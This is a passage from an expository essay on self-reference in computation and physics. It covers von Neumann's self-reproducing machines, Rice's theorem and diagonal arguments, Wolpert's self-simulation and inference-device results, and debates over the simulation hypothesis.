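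The plan also seems too large to fit inside the machine it describes. Arthur Burks edited von Neumann's lectures and an unfinished manuscript and published them in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. In the manuscript, the machines are patterns of cells on a grid. The plan of a machine that fills a rectangle of $N$ cells takes up at least $2N + 12$ cells, so no such machine could contain its own plan.

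Von Neumann's solution was to attach the plan to the outside of the machine and to use it in two ways. The machine has three parts. Part $A$ builds whatever a description specifies, part $B$ copies descriptions, and part $C$ switches the other two on and off. Write $d(X)$ for the description of a machine $X$, stored on a chain of parts that works like a tape. Given $d(X)$, the machine goes through these steps:

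1. $C$ starts $B$, which turns $d(X)$ into two copies.
2. $C$ starts $A$, which builds $X$ by following one copy and uses that copy up.
3. $C$ ties the other copy to $X$ and cuts the two of them loose.

If $X$ is the machine $A+B+C$ itself, the product is another $A+B+C$ with its own description attached. The parent has used up its description, but it can keep one if $B$ makes three copies.

The description covers $A$, $B$ and $C$. It does not need to cover the tape it is written on, because the copier gives the new machine its tape. The machine therefore follows the description once and copies it once, as the Python quine fills in its template once and quotes it once. Von Neumann denied that the argument was circular, because he had specified $A$, $B$ and $C$ in terms that apply to any $X$ before choosing $X$ to be those three parts. He regarded copying as the decisive step, since a copier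 of fixed size can copy a description of any length.

The two uses of the description also give the machine a simple kind of heredity. Suppose the description includes a fourth part, $D$, that plays no role in reproduction. A random change to the description of $D$ changes $D$ in the next machine and all its descendants. A change to the description of $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually makes the offspring sterile. Living cells likewise both copy their DNA and use it as instructions for making proteins.

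Von Neumann did not finish the detailed design on the grid. According to *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995), Thatcher completed the missing parts of the builder, and Codd found a version with fewer possible states per cell but a more complicated builder.

Durand and colleagues used the same idea to design a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges. The tiles can cover an infinite floor with matching edges, but only in patterns that never repeat. Any such floor divides into large square blocks, and each block behaves exactly like a single tile of the set. The colours inside a block record a computation that checks whether the block's edges follow the rules for tiles. One rule is that the tiles carry the program for this computation, so the program needs its own text to check that the blocks carry it too. The blocks form larger blocks in the same way, without end.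 Royce's nested maps shrink until they run out of room, but these copies get larger at every level, so the tiles don't need ever finer detail.

### The machine's state and the rest of the world

The robot's code is the same whether the lamp is on or off, so having the code does not give the robot a model of the room. The code also leaves out the system that runs it. The Python quine has only 41 characters because it relies on the Python interpreter, a much larger program that defines what `print` and the percent sign do. A self-description that included the interpreter would need the interpreter's code in the template as well, and it would still leave out the processor.

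A machine's state can be hard to find out even with a complete description of how the machine works. Svozil explains this in *Undecidability everywhere* with simple automata of a kind that Edward Moore studied in 1956. For example, a box might have a light, two buttons and three possible states. Button A turns on the light if the box is in state 1, and button B turns it on if the box is in state 2. Pressing either button also puts the box into state 1. Someone who presses A first and sees no light knows the box was in state 2 or 3, but it is now in state 1, and no further test will show which it was. Pressing B first may leave the same doubt between states 1 and 3. No sequence of presses is therefore certain to identify the original state.

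### Why code does not reveal behaviour

The program that prints its own length computes a fact about its text. Facts about what a program will do are much harder to get from the text. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as outputting 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it.

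Yanofsky derives this from the recursion theorem. Suppose a program $T$ could always decide whether a program has the property. Let $a$ be a program that has the property and $b$ one that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program $e$ that obtains its own code and runs $T$ on it. If $T$ outputs yes, $e$ then behaves like $b$, which lacks the property. If $T$ outputs no, $e$ behaves like $a$, which has it. Either way $T$ is wrong about $e$, so no such $T$ exists.

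This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that rules out every candidate by constructing, for each one, a case that does the opposite of the candidate's prediction. A program that contradicts a prediction of its own behaviour works the same way.

Rice's theorem applies to a program's own code too, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. Many programs, including the quine above, have behaviour that is easy to establish. Running any program for a thousand steps also shows what it does in those steps. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. The room with the robot has only $2^{1001}$ states, so its states must start to repeat within that many ticks, and in principle a large enough computer outside the room could track them until then.

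Short programs can run for a very long time. Svozil explains that the longest time a program of $n$ bits can run before it stops grows faster than any computable function of $n$. A Turing machine with two symbols and five states has a table of only ten rules, but a group of researchers proved in 2024 that the longest such a machine can run before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape, is 47,176,870 steps.

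### Being given a description and finding one

The recursion theorem starts from a program $p$ and gives a different program, $e$, that has access to its own code. It does not imply that a machine already running $p$ could discover the code of $p$. Many programs never obtain their own code, such as one that prints 0 and stops.

The theorem also doesn't give a program any way to check a description it already has. If someone adds the comment `# lamp` to the end of the Python quine, it still prints the original 41 characters, so its self-description is wrong and nothing in the program will detect the error. Svozil distinguishes between a self-description that an observer receives passively and one that it constructs by actively examining itself. An observer can never be sure that a description it was given is correct, and in general it cannot construct a complete one by examining itself.

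Von Neumann considered letting his machine inspect itself instead of giving it a description. To find out the state of a cell, the machine has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. The stimulus does not spread in the tape, whose cells are inactive, but in a working machine it could set off other parts and change what the machine was trying to copy. He thought it very likely that any procedure for copying a machine without a description would fail. But in 1977 Richard Laing showed that specially designed machines can reproduce by inspecting themselves.

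In the paper that contains the proof of self-representation, Svozil also gives an argument against complete self-inspection, for systems in which measuring something always changes it. Suppose a disturbance $\delta$ turns every outcome $o$ into a different outcome, so that $\delta(o) \neq o$ and $\delta$ has no fixed point. Let $g(m,n)$ be the outcome when the system applies measurement $n$ to measurement $m$, and define a new measurement $u$ by

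$$u(m) = \delta(g(m,m)).$$

If $u$ were one of the measurements the system can make, say measurement $k$, then applying it to itself would give $g(k,k) = \delta(g(k,k))$. This is impossible because $\delta$ changes every outcome, so there is at least one measurement the system cannot make. The argument assumes that every measurement changes its object, but a program can read a stored text without altering it.

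If a machine can watch its own behaviour undisturbed but cannot read its code, it has to infer a rule from examples. E. Mark Gold proved that for every mechanical method of doing this there is a computable rule that the method fails to find. The result also applies to an observer outside the machine, but not to the robot, which can read its program instead of inferring it.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove for formally defined programs that a self-contained program can deliberately rewrite every part of itself only if it has a description of itself and the machinery to expand that description. They conjecture that there is an "introspection threshold" for lasting self-improvement. From their assessment of published experiments, they conclude that the evidence does not show that current language models have crossed it.

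## Whether a computer can simulate the universe it is in

A program that has its own code still lacks the state of its machine and of everything else. It might be able to calculate both if it also had the law of its universe and the initial state of its surroundings. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that under two assumptions a computer can calculate the exact state of its whole universe in this way, including its own state. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on a computer. If Wolpert's assumptions hold for our universe, the computer running it could be one that we run ourselves.

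### A computable law and a universal computer

Wolpert's function $g(t, w_0, n_0) = (w_t, n_t)$ maps the starting states of the surroundings and the computer's memory to their states after $t$ ticks. The memory can grow, but the surroundings have only finitely many possible states.

One assumption is that the universe has a *computable law*, meaning that $g$ is computable.

The other is that the universe contains a *universal computer*, one that can run any program. Self-simulation needs a strict version of this. Someone loads program $k$ into the computer and leaves the data $y$ in the surroundings, and the computer reads the data after it starts, as a laptop reads an external disk. If $k$ halts on $y$, there must be a time $\tau$ at which the memory contains the output:

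$$g(\tau, y, k)_N = \varphi_k(y).$$

The subscript $N$ marks the computer's part of the state, and $\varphi_k(y)$ is again the output of program $k$ on input $y$. The room with the robot has a computable law but no universal computer, because 1,000 bits of memory are too few to run most programs.

A universe with a universal computer can simulate any universe with a computable law. Wolpert calls this the *simulation lemma*. It holds because the law of the simulated universe is a program, and the computer can run any program. Here, to simulate a universe means that for every starting state of that universe and every later time, there is a way to set up the computer so that it halts with the simulated universe's state at that time in its memory. That state is a pair $(w, n)$, which the memory holds as a single string $\langle w, n \rangle$.

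### Starting the simulation from the right state

A computer that simulates its own universe has to start the simulation from the state its universe really started in. That state includes the simulation program in the computer's own memory. For a given target time and given surroundings, let $L(n)$ be what someone would have to load into the computer to simulate a universe whose computer starts with memory $n$. If $L(n)$ differs from $n$, the computer simulates a universe that is like its own except that its computer contains a different program. An exact self-simulation therefore needs a fixed point,

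$$n = L(n).$$

The simulation lemma does not show that any computer can simulate the universe it is in. If none could, no universe could have both a computable law and a universal computer.

Giving the computer a description of itself as an extra input does not help. Suppose a machine $U$ takes a description of any machine, together with some data $w$, and calculates what that machine would do with $w$. Given a description of $U$ and the data $w$, it calculates what $U$ would do with $w$ alone. But its actual input also included the description of $U$, so it has simulated a different computation from the one it is performing. To simulate its own computation, it would need an input that contained a copy of that whole input, which would contain another copy, and so on without end.

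The recursion theorem avoids this problem. Choose a target time $t$. Because the law is computable, some program works out the state at time $t$ from two inputs, the starting memory and the starting surroundings. By the theorem, there is a program $n^*$ that gets the same result from the surroundings alone, with its own text as the starting memory:

$$\varphi_{n^*}(w) = \langle g(t, w, n^*) \rangle \quad \text{for every } w.$$

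Now load $n^*$ into the computer. Since the computer is universal, there is a time $\tau$ at which

$$g(\tau, w_0, n^*)_N = \varphi_{n^*}(w_0) = \langle g(t, w_0, n^*) \rangle.$$

The left side is the content of the memory at time $\tau$, and the right side is the state of the whole universe at time $t$, calculated from its actual starting state. This is Wolpert's *self-simulation lemma*. The same program works for every starting state of the surroundings, and an ordinary program can find $n^*$ from the law and the target time.

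Wolpert gives the example of a laptop whose memory can grow. At tick 0 it contains $n^*$. It first reads a description of everything outside it, including its user. The user then cuts it off from the rest of the universe and lets it run. When it halts, its memory contains the state of the laptop, the user and everything else at tick $t$.

The simulation contains a series of laptops, each simulating the next, but the series is finite because each simulation lags behind the universe it simulates. Suppose the laptop takes ten ticks to calculate one tick of the universe, so it finishes simulating tick 1,000 at about tick 10,000. At tick 1,000, it has only simulated the universe up to tick 100. The simulated laptop at tick 100 has reached tick 10, and the laptop inside that simulation has reached tick 1. A laptop at tick 1 has not yet finished simulating a single tick, so the series stops there.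 Royce's nested maps can keep shrinking because space can be divided without end, but these simulations shrink in time, which comes in whole ticks. Some critics of the simulation hypothesis have argued that each level of simulation must have less computing power than the one above. The lemma refutes this for computers whose memory can grow.

A different target time generally needs a different program. Storing the target time in the starting memory of a single program would not let anyone choose it, because the recursion theorem fixes the whole of that memory.

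### Why the result comes late

Wolpert also proved that a self-simulating computer cannot finish by the tick it is simulating, however fast it is. Suppose it finished at some time $\tau$ no later than $t$. By the definition of "simulate", the computer halts when it finishes and its memory stays as it is. At time $t$ the memory would therefore still contain the result, which is the state of the universe at time $t$:

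$$n_t = \langle w_t, n_t \rangle.$$

The memory would have to equal an encoding of both itself and the state of its surroundings. If the surroundings have more than one possible state, describing that state takes at least one bit, so the encoding is longer than the memory. No finite string is longer than itself, so $\tau$ must be later than $t$.

Repeatedly replacing $n_t$ on the right with the whole right-hand side gives an infinitely long string. A short program could print that string forever, and the computer could store the program instead. Wolpert answers that nobody could decode it, because a program writing out the full string would never finish.

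The proof assumes that an encoded pair is always longer than the memory alone. A standard way to encode two whole numbers as one breaks this rule in a single case:

$$\langle w, n \rangle = \frac{(w+n)(w+n+1)}{2} + n.$$

This gives $\langle 0, 0 \rangle = 0$, so if a memory and its surroundings were both in state 0, the memory would correctly describe both. The same kind of lucky match between one string and one state was possible in the room.

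The proof also depends on the result staying in memory. Without that condition, the robot could describe the whole room in advance. Suppose the lamp is on and the robot's program does nothing when the other 800 bits are all 0. At tick 10 the robot writes, in some short code, that at tick 20 the lamp will be on, the first 200 bits will contain the program and the rest will be 0. It then erases this record without ever setting the arm bit to 1. At tick 20 all 1,001 bits are as the robot predicted. The time-delay lemma therefore rules out a complete description only if it is still in memory at the moment it describes.

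### Solutions that cheat

A computer can satisfy the self-simulation lemma without simulating much. In Wolpert's most blatant example, a computer stays blank until time $t$ and then just copies the state of its surroundings. Since the computer was blank at time $t$, the copy amounts to a complete description of the universe at that time.

To exclude this, Wolpert adds a condition called *shielding*. After some early tick $k$, nothing in the surroundings may affect the computer. If $\gamma$ is the law for a single tick, the condition is that

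$$[\gamma^{t-k}(w, n_k)]_N$$

is the same for every state $w$ that the surroundings might be in at tick $k$.

A shielded computer can still take a shortcut by copying $w_0$ at the start and then only counting ticks until time $t$. It can easily record its own state at that time, because its memory contains only the copy, the target time and a counter that has just reached it. It then calculates $w_t$ from the copy and adds the result to the record. Wolpert regards this as a milder form of cheating, since the computer doesn't start simulating until the target time has passed.

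Repeating the shortcut removes the idle time. Suppose the computer finishes copying $w_0$ at tick 10 and needs two ticks to calculate one tick of its surroundings. Let $r_{10}$ be its internal condition at tick 10, such as the position of its reading head. The universe at tick 10 then consists of a memory containing $w_0$, a machine in condition $r_{10}$ and surroundings in state $w_{10}$. The computer keeps $w_0$, adds $r_{10}$, and spends 20 ticks calculating $w_{10}$. At tick 30 its memory contains exactly $w_0$, $r_{10}$ and $w_{10}$, which together describe the universe at tick 10, and it starts the next round.

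| Tick | Contents of the memory | Moment they describe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $w_0$ | none yet |
| 30 | $w_0, r_{10}, w_{10}$ | tick 10 |
| 70 | $w_0, r_{10}, w_{10}, r_{30}, w_{30}$ | tick 30 |
| 150 | $w_0, r_{10}, w_{10}, r_{30}, w_{30}, r_{70}, w_{70}$ | tick 70 |

Wolpert calls this *nested self-simulation*. It produces complete and correct descriptions of the universe in the right order, but only for some ticks. In this example the delay doubles each time. A computer that could calculate its surroundings as fast as they change would stay a constant 10 ticks behind. Wolpert leaves open how closely spaced the described ticks can be in general.

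The procedure works because the old contents of the memory serve as their own description, like the note on the map that referred the reader to the map itself. The computer keeps a record of what it has done and calculates only its surroundings, not what it will do next. Self-simulation in Wolpert's sense can therefore be closer to accurate record-keeping than to self-prediction.

### Whether our universe allows it

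Wolpert's lemmas establish a logical possibility, but Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets their conditions. For example, no real memory can grow without limit. This may not matter for a single target time, since a computation that halts uses only a finite amount of memory. Another, weaker lemma of Wolpert's requires only that the computer can run its own self-simulation program. But a finite memory would have to be mostly blank at the target time, so that a short description of the blank part would leave room to describe the rest of the universe.

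Somebody must also load a suitable program onto the computer before it starts. Wolpert did not work out how long it would take to find the program or to run it. Wolpert also used Rice's theorem to prove that, when the computer's surroundings have infinitely many possible states, no program can always decide whether a universe can simulate itself.

The most demanding requirement is an exact copy of the starting state of the surroundings. Copying a large world takes many ticks, and the world changes in the meantime. To avoid this, Wolpert suggests giving the computer a special instruction that copies any amount of data in one tick. Wolpert also sketches how a part of our universe might qualify. It would be an isolated region that contains a computer with unlimited memory and is described coarsely enough for classical physics to apply. The description would have to determine its own future,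 which it does not do if the details it omits can grow into large differences, as they do in the weather.

Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, argue that no computer can exactly simulate the universe it is in. Suppose it finishes calculating the universe's state at $t_1$ before $t_1$. It then starts work on a later time, which changes its memory, so its calculation of its own state at $t_1$ is wrong. Their conclusion follows only if a simulation has to be ready by the moment it describes. Wolpert drops that premise, and the laptop finishes after the moment it simulates. Neukart and colleagues also say that, other obstacles aside, a computer that finished exactly at $t_1$ would be correct. The time-delay lemma rules this out for a computer that halts and keeps its result.

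They also argue that an endless series of simulated computers would use up all resources, but the lag keeps the series finite. Their objections from physics are harder to answer. They estimate that the universe contains $10^{78}$ to $10^{82}$ particles and argue that an exact simulation would need at least as many. Quantum uncertainty prevents an exact measurement of the starting state, and the *no-cloning theorem* rules out a device that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. They add that chance events would make even two identical simulations diverge.

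These objections dispute Wolpert's assumption of an exact copy of $w_0$ or of a deterministic law. His framework can represent chance by giving a machine an extra tape of random digits. But an exact self-simulation would need the same digits that the universe used, and a shielded computer could not collect them as they came up. Wolpert leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

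*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) also bases its case on physical resources, using the link between information and energy to argue that we almost certainly do not live in a simulation. Such an argument can be right about our universe without contradicting Wolpert's lemmas, which hold for any universe that meets their conditions.

### The argument from undecidability

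In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that physical law is computable. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with finitely many axioms and mechanical rules of proof. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements. Faizal and colleagues conclude that a complete theory needs an additional, non-algorithmic source of truths, and they hold that this source exists in nature. They argue that the universe cannot be a simulation, because a simulation is an algorithm and would leave those truths out.

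The weak step in the argument is the inference from what a theory can prove to what a universe can do. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates the difference with the Game of Life. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but anyone can work out the next generation of any finite pattern by applying the rule to each cell, without answering that question. Redden argues that to show that no algorithm could simulate our universe, one would need a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and nobody has found one.

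Faizal and colleagues point to undecidable questions in physics, such as whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. Wolpert thinks such results do not conflict with a computable law because they concern properties that no experiment can measure.

Another of their premises is false as stated. They cite Gregory Chaitin for the claim that a formal system can decide no statement above a certain algorithmic complexity. But any system with ordinary arithmetic can prove $x = x$ for every whole number $x$, including numbers whose shortest description is enormous. Chaitin's theorem instead limits a system's ability to prove that a particular string has high complexity.

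### Worlds that copy their laws but not their state

The self-similar tiles from the discussion of the recursion theorem are a weaker kind of self-simulation. A tiled floor does not change over time, so its only laws are the rules about which edges may touch. Each block of $N \times N$ tiles obeys the same rules as a single tile, and Durand and colleagues require that every floor divide into such blocks in exactly one way.

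To ensure this, each tile's colours include its coordinates within its block, which determine where one block ends and the next begins. Some tiles form wires that carry the colours on the block's border to its centre, where a computation checks them, using one row of tiles for each step.

A block has room for this computation because the laws take up so little space. A tile's two coordinates take about 20 bits in a block 1,000 tiles wide and about 40 bits in a block a million tiles wide. The second block is a thousand times wider, but the numbers to check are only twice as long, so a large enough block can contain the whole computation.

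The state of the floor is a different matter. Suppose every tile comes in two versions, marked 0 and 1, with the same edge colours. Because blocks behave like tiles, every block also carries a mark of its own, and so does every block of blocks. Durand and colleagues point out that the marks at different levels have nothing to do with each other. A block therefore follows the same laws as a tile, but its mark gives no information about the marks of the tiles. Higher levels have fewer blocks, so all these marks together average only

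$$1 + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^4} + \dots$$

bits per tile, which is a finite amount.

Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2008), in *Fixed Point and Aperiodic Tilings*, also designed self-similar tiles that allow repairs. If someone removes a square of tiles from a large enough area, they can fill the hole by changing tiles only within a distance proportional to its width. The repaired pattern obeys the laws, but if the missing tiles carried free marks, the rest of the floor would not show what those marks had been.

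*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) extends the idea to a world that changes over time, a grid of quantum cells in which each block acts as a larger cell under the same law. The repetition at every level lets the grid correct errors. It is not obvious that any block is big enough, because a larger block that takes longer over each step also makes its cells store longer coordinates. If $M$ is the width of a block and $T$ is the time it takes to carry out one step as a larger cell, the conditions are roughly

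$$M \ge \text{polylog}(M, T), \qquad T \ge \text{poly}(M),$$

where "poly" stands for some fixed power and "polylog" for some fixed power of a logarithm. Logarithms grow so slowly that some finite $M$ and $T$ satisfy both. Even then, the grid corrects its errors only if it starts in a suitably encoded state.

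## Why no device can be guaranteed to predict itself

Wolpert's self-simulating computers finish simulating a moment after it has passed. A prediction must come before the event, so the event can depend on the prediction. A short program can use this dependence to defeat any predictor.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a program P takes the code of any program that prints "yes" or "no" and tries to predict which it will print. For every such P, a diagonal argument like the one behind Rice's theorem gives a program D that P fails to predict. D obtains its own code by the method of Kleene's recursion theorem, runs P on that code, and prints the opposite of P's answer.

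In Python, D differs in only one instruction from the earlier program that printed its own length:

```
s='me="s=%r;exec(s)"%s;print(not P(me))';exec(s)
```

True stands for "yes" and False for "no", and `not` swaps them. The command `P` is the predictor. If Python has no such command, D can include P's code inside the quotation marks.

If P answers "yes", D prints "no", and if P answers "no", D prints "yes". If P never answers, D waits forever and prints nothing. So P is either wrong about D or silent about it. (Letting P answer at random opens a way out, which matters for the idealised Bayesian reasoners discussed later.)

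Suppose P runs each program for a million steps, reports what it prints, and answers "no" if it has printed nothing by then. When D runs this P on D's code, P starts a second copy of D, which starts a second copy of P. The second P also needs a million steps before it gives up, so the first one runs out of time and answers "no", and D prints "yes". If P instead runs each program until the program prints something, it is never wrong, but on D it starts a copy of D, which starts another P, and so on without end.

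Another program could predict D by running P on D's code and reporting the opposite of P's answer, which would be correct whenever P answers. But this second predictor has its own opposing program, which it can't predict.

The same construction proves Turing's 1936 result that no program can solve the *halting problem* in every case. The problem is to decide from a program's code and input whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. Then we could write a perfect P that uses H to find out whether a program stops, runs it to the end if it does, and answers "no" if it doesn't. This P would always answer, and it would be right about every program that prints "yes" or "no". D shows that no such P exists, so H doesn't exist either.

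Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* gives the more usual proof, in which a program receives another program's code, runs the halting test on it, and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The contradiction comes when the program receives its own code. Svozil also applies the result to physics. If a physical system can run any program, no method can predict in every case whether its computation will ever stop. Each next step can still be easy to calculate, as in the Game of Life.

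### A program that predicts itself correctly

D proves that no predictor that always answers is right about all programs. It is also true that no predictor can output the opposite of its own output, but that is true of anything, because a "yes" is not a "no". People sometimes conclude from one or the other that no program can predict itself, which is false:

```
print("The next line will be 7"); print(7)
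```

This program makes a prediction about itself, and the prediction comes true every time.

A program can predict its own output without the programmer making the prediction for it. For example, it could obtain its own code, find that the last instruction is `print(7)`, and announce that it will print 7. It could not find this out by running its own code to the end, because the copy would have to run another copy first, and so on. Reading the last line works for this program but fails for many others.

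The program can announce its output correctly because its last instruction doesn't use the announcement. If that instruction printed the announced number plus one, no announcement would be correct.

The same difference appears when someone asks a predictor about the answer it is about to give. If the question is "Will your answer to this question be yes?", both "yes" and "no" are correct. "Will your answer to this question be no?" has no correct answer, because answering "yes" makes the correct answer "no", and answering "no" makes it "yes". Wolpert built a theory of physical prediction on the second question.

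### Inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the set $U$ of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history $u$ covers all of space and time. Anything a device might try to find out, such as whether a lamp will be on at noon, is a function $\Gamma(u)$ of the history, with at least two possible values.

The device is part of the universe, so the history fixes everything about it. Wolpert's definition uses only two of these facts. The *setup* $X(u)$ is how someone has prepared the device, including any program, data and question it was given. The *conclusion* $Y(u)$ is its final answer, $1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no". An *inference device* is any pair of functions $(X, Y)$ on $U$ for which each answer occurs in at least one history.

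A device *weakly infers* $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can have, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, there must be a setup $x$ such that, for every history $u$,

$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u)),$$

where $\delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u))$ is the correct answer: $1$ if $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$ and $-1$ otherwise.

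Suppose a universe has only four possible histories, because the device's setup can be either of two questions and the lamp can be on or off at noon.

| History | Setup | Lamp at noon | Conclusion | Correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will the lamp be on?" | on | yes | no |
| b | "Will the lamp be on?" | off | no | yes |
| c | "Will the lamp be off?" | on | no | yes |
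| d | "Will the lamp be off?" | off | yes | no |

This device weakly infers the state of the lamp. With the first setup, the history must be a or b, with the second it must be c or d, and the conclusion is correct in every case. The definition doesn't specify how the device reaches its conclusion.

Now compare the last two columns. They differ in every row, so no setup can guarantee a correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?" The same happens with any device. Let $\Gamma$ be the device's own conclusion $Y$, and let $\gamma$ be "no". The correct answer is then $-Y(u)$, so the device would need a setup $x$ such that

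$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

in every history with that setup. At least one history has it, and no number in $\{1, -1\}$ equals its own negative. So no device weakly infers its own conclusion, and for every device there is a yes-or-no question that it can't be relied on to answer.

The question doesn't have to mention the device's conclusion. In the table, the conclusion is "no" exactly when the lamp is not in the state named in the setup's question. So "Will the lamp be in the other state?" is the same question in different words, and the device gets it wrong in all four histories.

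Wolpert gives a version of this argument for a whole deterministic universe. Let $H$ be the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the device's display shows "yes" at 11 o'clock. Suppose the device is asked at 10 o'clock whether the universe will be outside $H$ at noon, and its answer is read from the display at 11. If the laws of physics never lead two different states to the same one, the universe will be outside $H$ at noon exactly when the display shows "no" at 11, so the device can't answer correctly.

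### Why a better device does not help

The proof doesn't depend on the device's memory, speed or computing power. $X$ and $Y$ can be any functions, so the result also covers a computer that is infinitely fast or that can solve the halting problem. The proof doesn't depend on timing either. Wolpert points out that the same definitions apply to devices that observe the present or remember the past, and that the result still holds if the device gives its answer after the event in question.

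Even giving the device the correct answer doesn't help. Suppose its setup includes a note with the correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?" In history a, the note would read "no". If the device copied the note, its conclusion would be "no", which would make the correct answer "yes" and the note wrong. The note can be correct only if the device concludes the opposite. Similarly, a self-simulating laptop's memory might contain an exact description of the universe at an earlier tick. Somebody outside could work out the laptop's final "yes" or "no" from that description, but the laptop still couldn't give the correct answer as its conclusion.

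Adding a second device doesn't remove the limit either. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, imagines that Laplace builds a second intelligence to answer the question that defeats the first, then a third, and finally an overseer that picks the right intelligence for each question. Together they form a single device, whose conclusion is the answer the overseer passes on, and that device also has a question it can't answer. A person who reads a computer's prediction and then makes up their mind is also a single device.

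Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because even a deterministic universe could not contain an intelligence that reliably predicted everything about it. The proof doesn't apply to a predictor outside the universe, because that predictor's conclusions are not part of any history in $U$.

A computer can't be guaranteed to predict itself because it can be asked a question about its own answer. Even a computer with unlimited time fails on that question, while a slow one can be right about most others long before the event. Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, an early version of the theory, misleadingly presented the result as a limit on speed. In that version, nobody can build a computer that is certain to process information faster than the universe does.

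### Two devices that try to predict each other

The early version used two computers so the argument would not depend on whether a computer can refer to itself. In the later terminology, two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that at most one of two distinguishable devices can weakly infer the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each be guaranteed to predict the other's conclusion. Then Bob would have a setup in which he is guaranteed to answer "Is Alice's conclusion yes?" correctly, so his conclusion would be the same as hers. Alice would have a setup in which she is guaranteed to answer "Is Bob's conclusion no?" correctly, so her conclusion would be the opposite of his. Because the two are distinguishable, some possible history has both setups, and in that history their conclusions would have to be both the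 same and opposite, which is impossible.

*Physical Limits of Inference* illustrates this with a grid. Each square is a possible history and holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, the yellow device's setup is the column, and each device's conclusion is the direction of its own particle. The purple device infers the yellow one if the two particles match all along some row and are opposite all along another. For the yellow device to infer the purple one as well, some column would have to contain only matching pairs and another only opposite pairs. But the column of opposite pairs would cross the row of matching pairs, and the two particles in the square where they cross can't both match and be opposite.

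One of the two devices may still infer the other. The theorem only rules out inference in both directions, so among any number of devices that people can set up independently, at most one can infer all the rest. Suppose somebody builds a computer meant to predict any system outside it. They can presumably build an exact copy too, and at least one of the two computers will be unable to infer the other, even if nothing passes between them after their setup.

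Devices with linked setups can infer each other. Suppose a single switch controls both devices. One position makes their conclusions the same, and the other makes them opposite. Each device then has a setup for both questions about its partner. The contradiction never arises, because one device can't be set to "same" while the other is set to "opposite".

Wolpert also found that three devices can infer each other in a circle if any two of them can be set up independently, but not if all three can. For example, each device could have a switch that makes its conclusion the same as or the opposite of the next device's. Going once round the circle has to lead back to the starting conclusion, so the number of switches set to "opposite" must be even. Any two switches can therefore be in any position, but together they determine the position of the third.

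By analogy with a universal computer, Wolpert defined a stronger kind of inference. In *strong inference*, one device infers what another concludes, and the first device's setup also forces the second into any chosen setup. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are linked. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

### Devices that are only usually right

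So far a device has had to be right in every history with a given setup. Wolpert also considered devices that are right with some probability. Each history is assigned a probability, and a device scores $1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. For each question about $\Gamma$, we take the highest average score that any setup gives. The device's *accuracy* $\epsilon$ is the mean of these scores over all the questions. An accuracy of 1 means the device is always right, and 0 is no better than tossing a coin.

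Every device has an accuracy of exactly 0 about its own conclusion, because it scores $1$ on "Is your conclusion yes?" and $-1$ on "Is your conclusion no?", whatever the probabilities are.

For two devices, the result depends on how often their setups conflict. If the devices only have to be distinguishable, both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1. Wolpert's example amounts to two devices whose setups are again "same" and "opposite". In it, both devices are set to "same" 94 percent of the time, and their conclusions match. The other three combinations each occur 2 percent of the time, and in those the conclusions differ. A device set to "opposite" is therefore always right, and one set to "same" is right in 94 cases out of 96. Each device has an accuracy of about 0.98, although by the theorem they can't both be infallible. Every combination of setups is possible, as distinguishability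 requires, but the setups differ, making one device wrong, only 4 percent of the time.

There is a much stricter limit if three conditions hold: each device has exactly two setups, both setups are equally likely, and one device's setup carries no statistical information about the other's. The accuracies then satisfy

$$\epsilon_1 \epsilon_2 \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

To see why, call each device's setups A and B, and let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the two conclusions agree when the first device has setup A and the second has setup B. A device's accuracy is then the amount by which its own setup changes the chance of agreement:

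$$\epsilon_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_{AA} + p_{AB} - p_{BA} - p_{BB}|, \qquad \epsilon_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_{AA} + p_{BA} - p_{AB} - p_{BB}|.$$

With $a = p_{AA} - p_{BB}$ and $b = p_{AB} - p_{BA}$, these become $\frac{1}{2}|a+b|$ and $\frac{1}{2}|a-b|$. Their sum is the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$, which is at most 1 because $a$ and $b$ are differences between probabilities. Two nonnegative numbers that add up to at most 1 have a product of at most $\frac{1}{4}$. The bound on the sum also implies that if one device is perfectly accurate about the other, the second is no more accurate about the first than a coin flip.

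The devices reach the limit when both accuracies are $\frac{1}{2}$. Each device can then answer one question about the other device perfectly but has to guess on the second question, so it is right 75 percent of the time on average.

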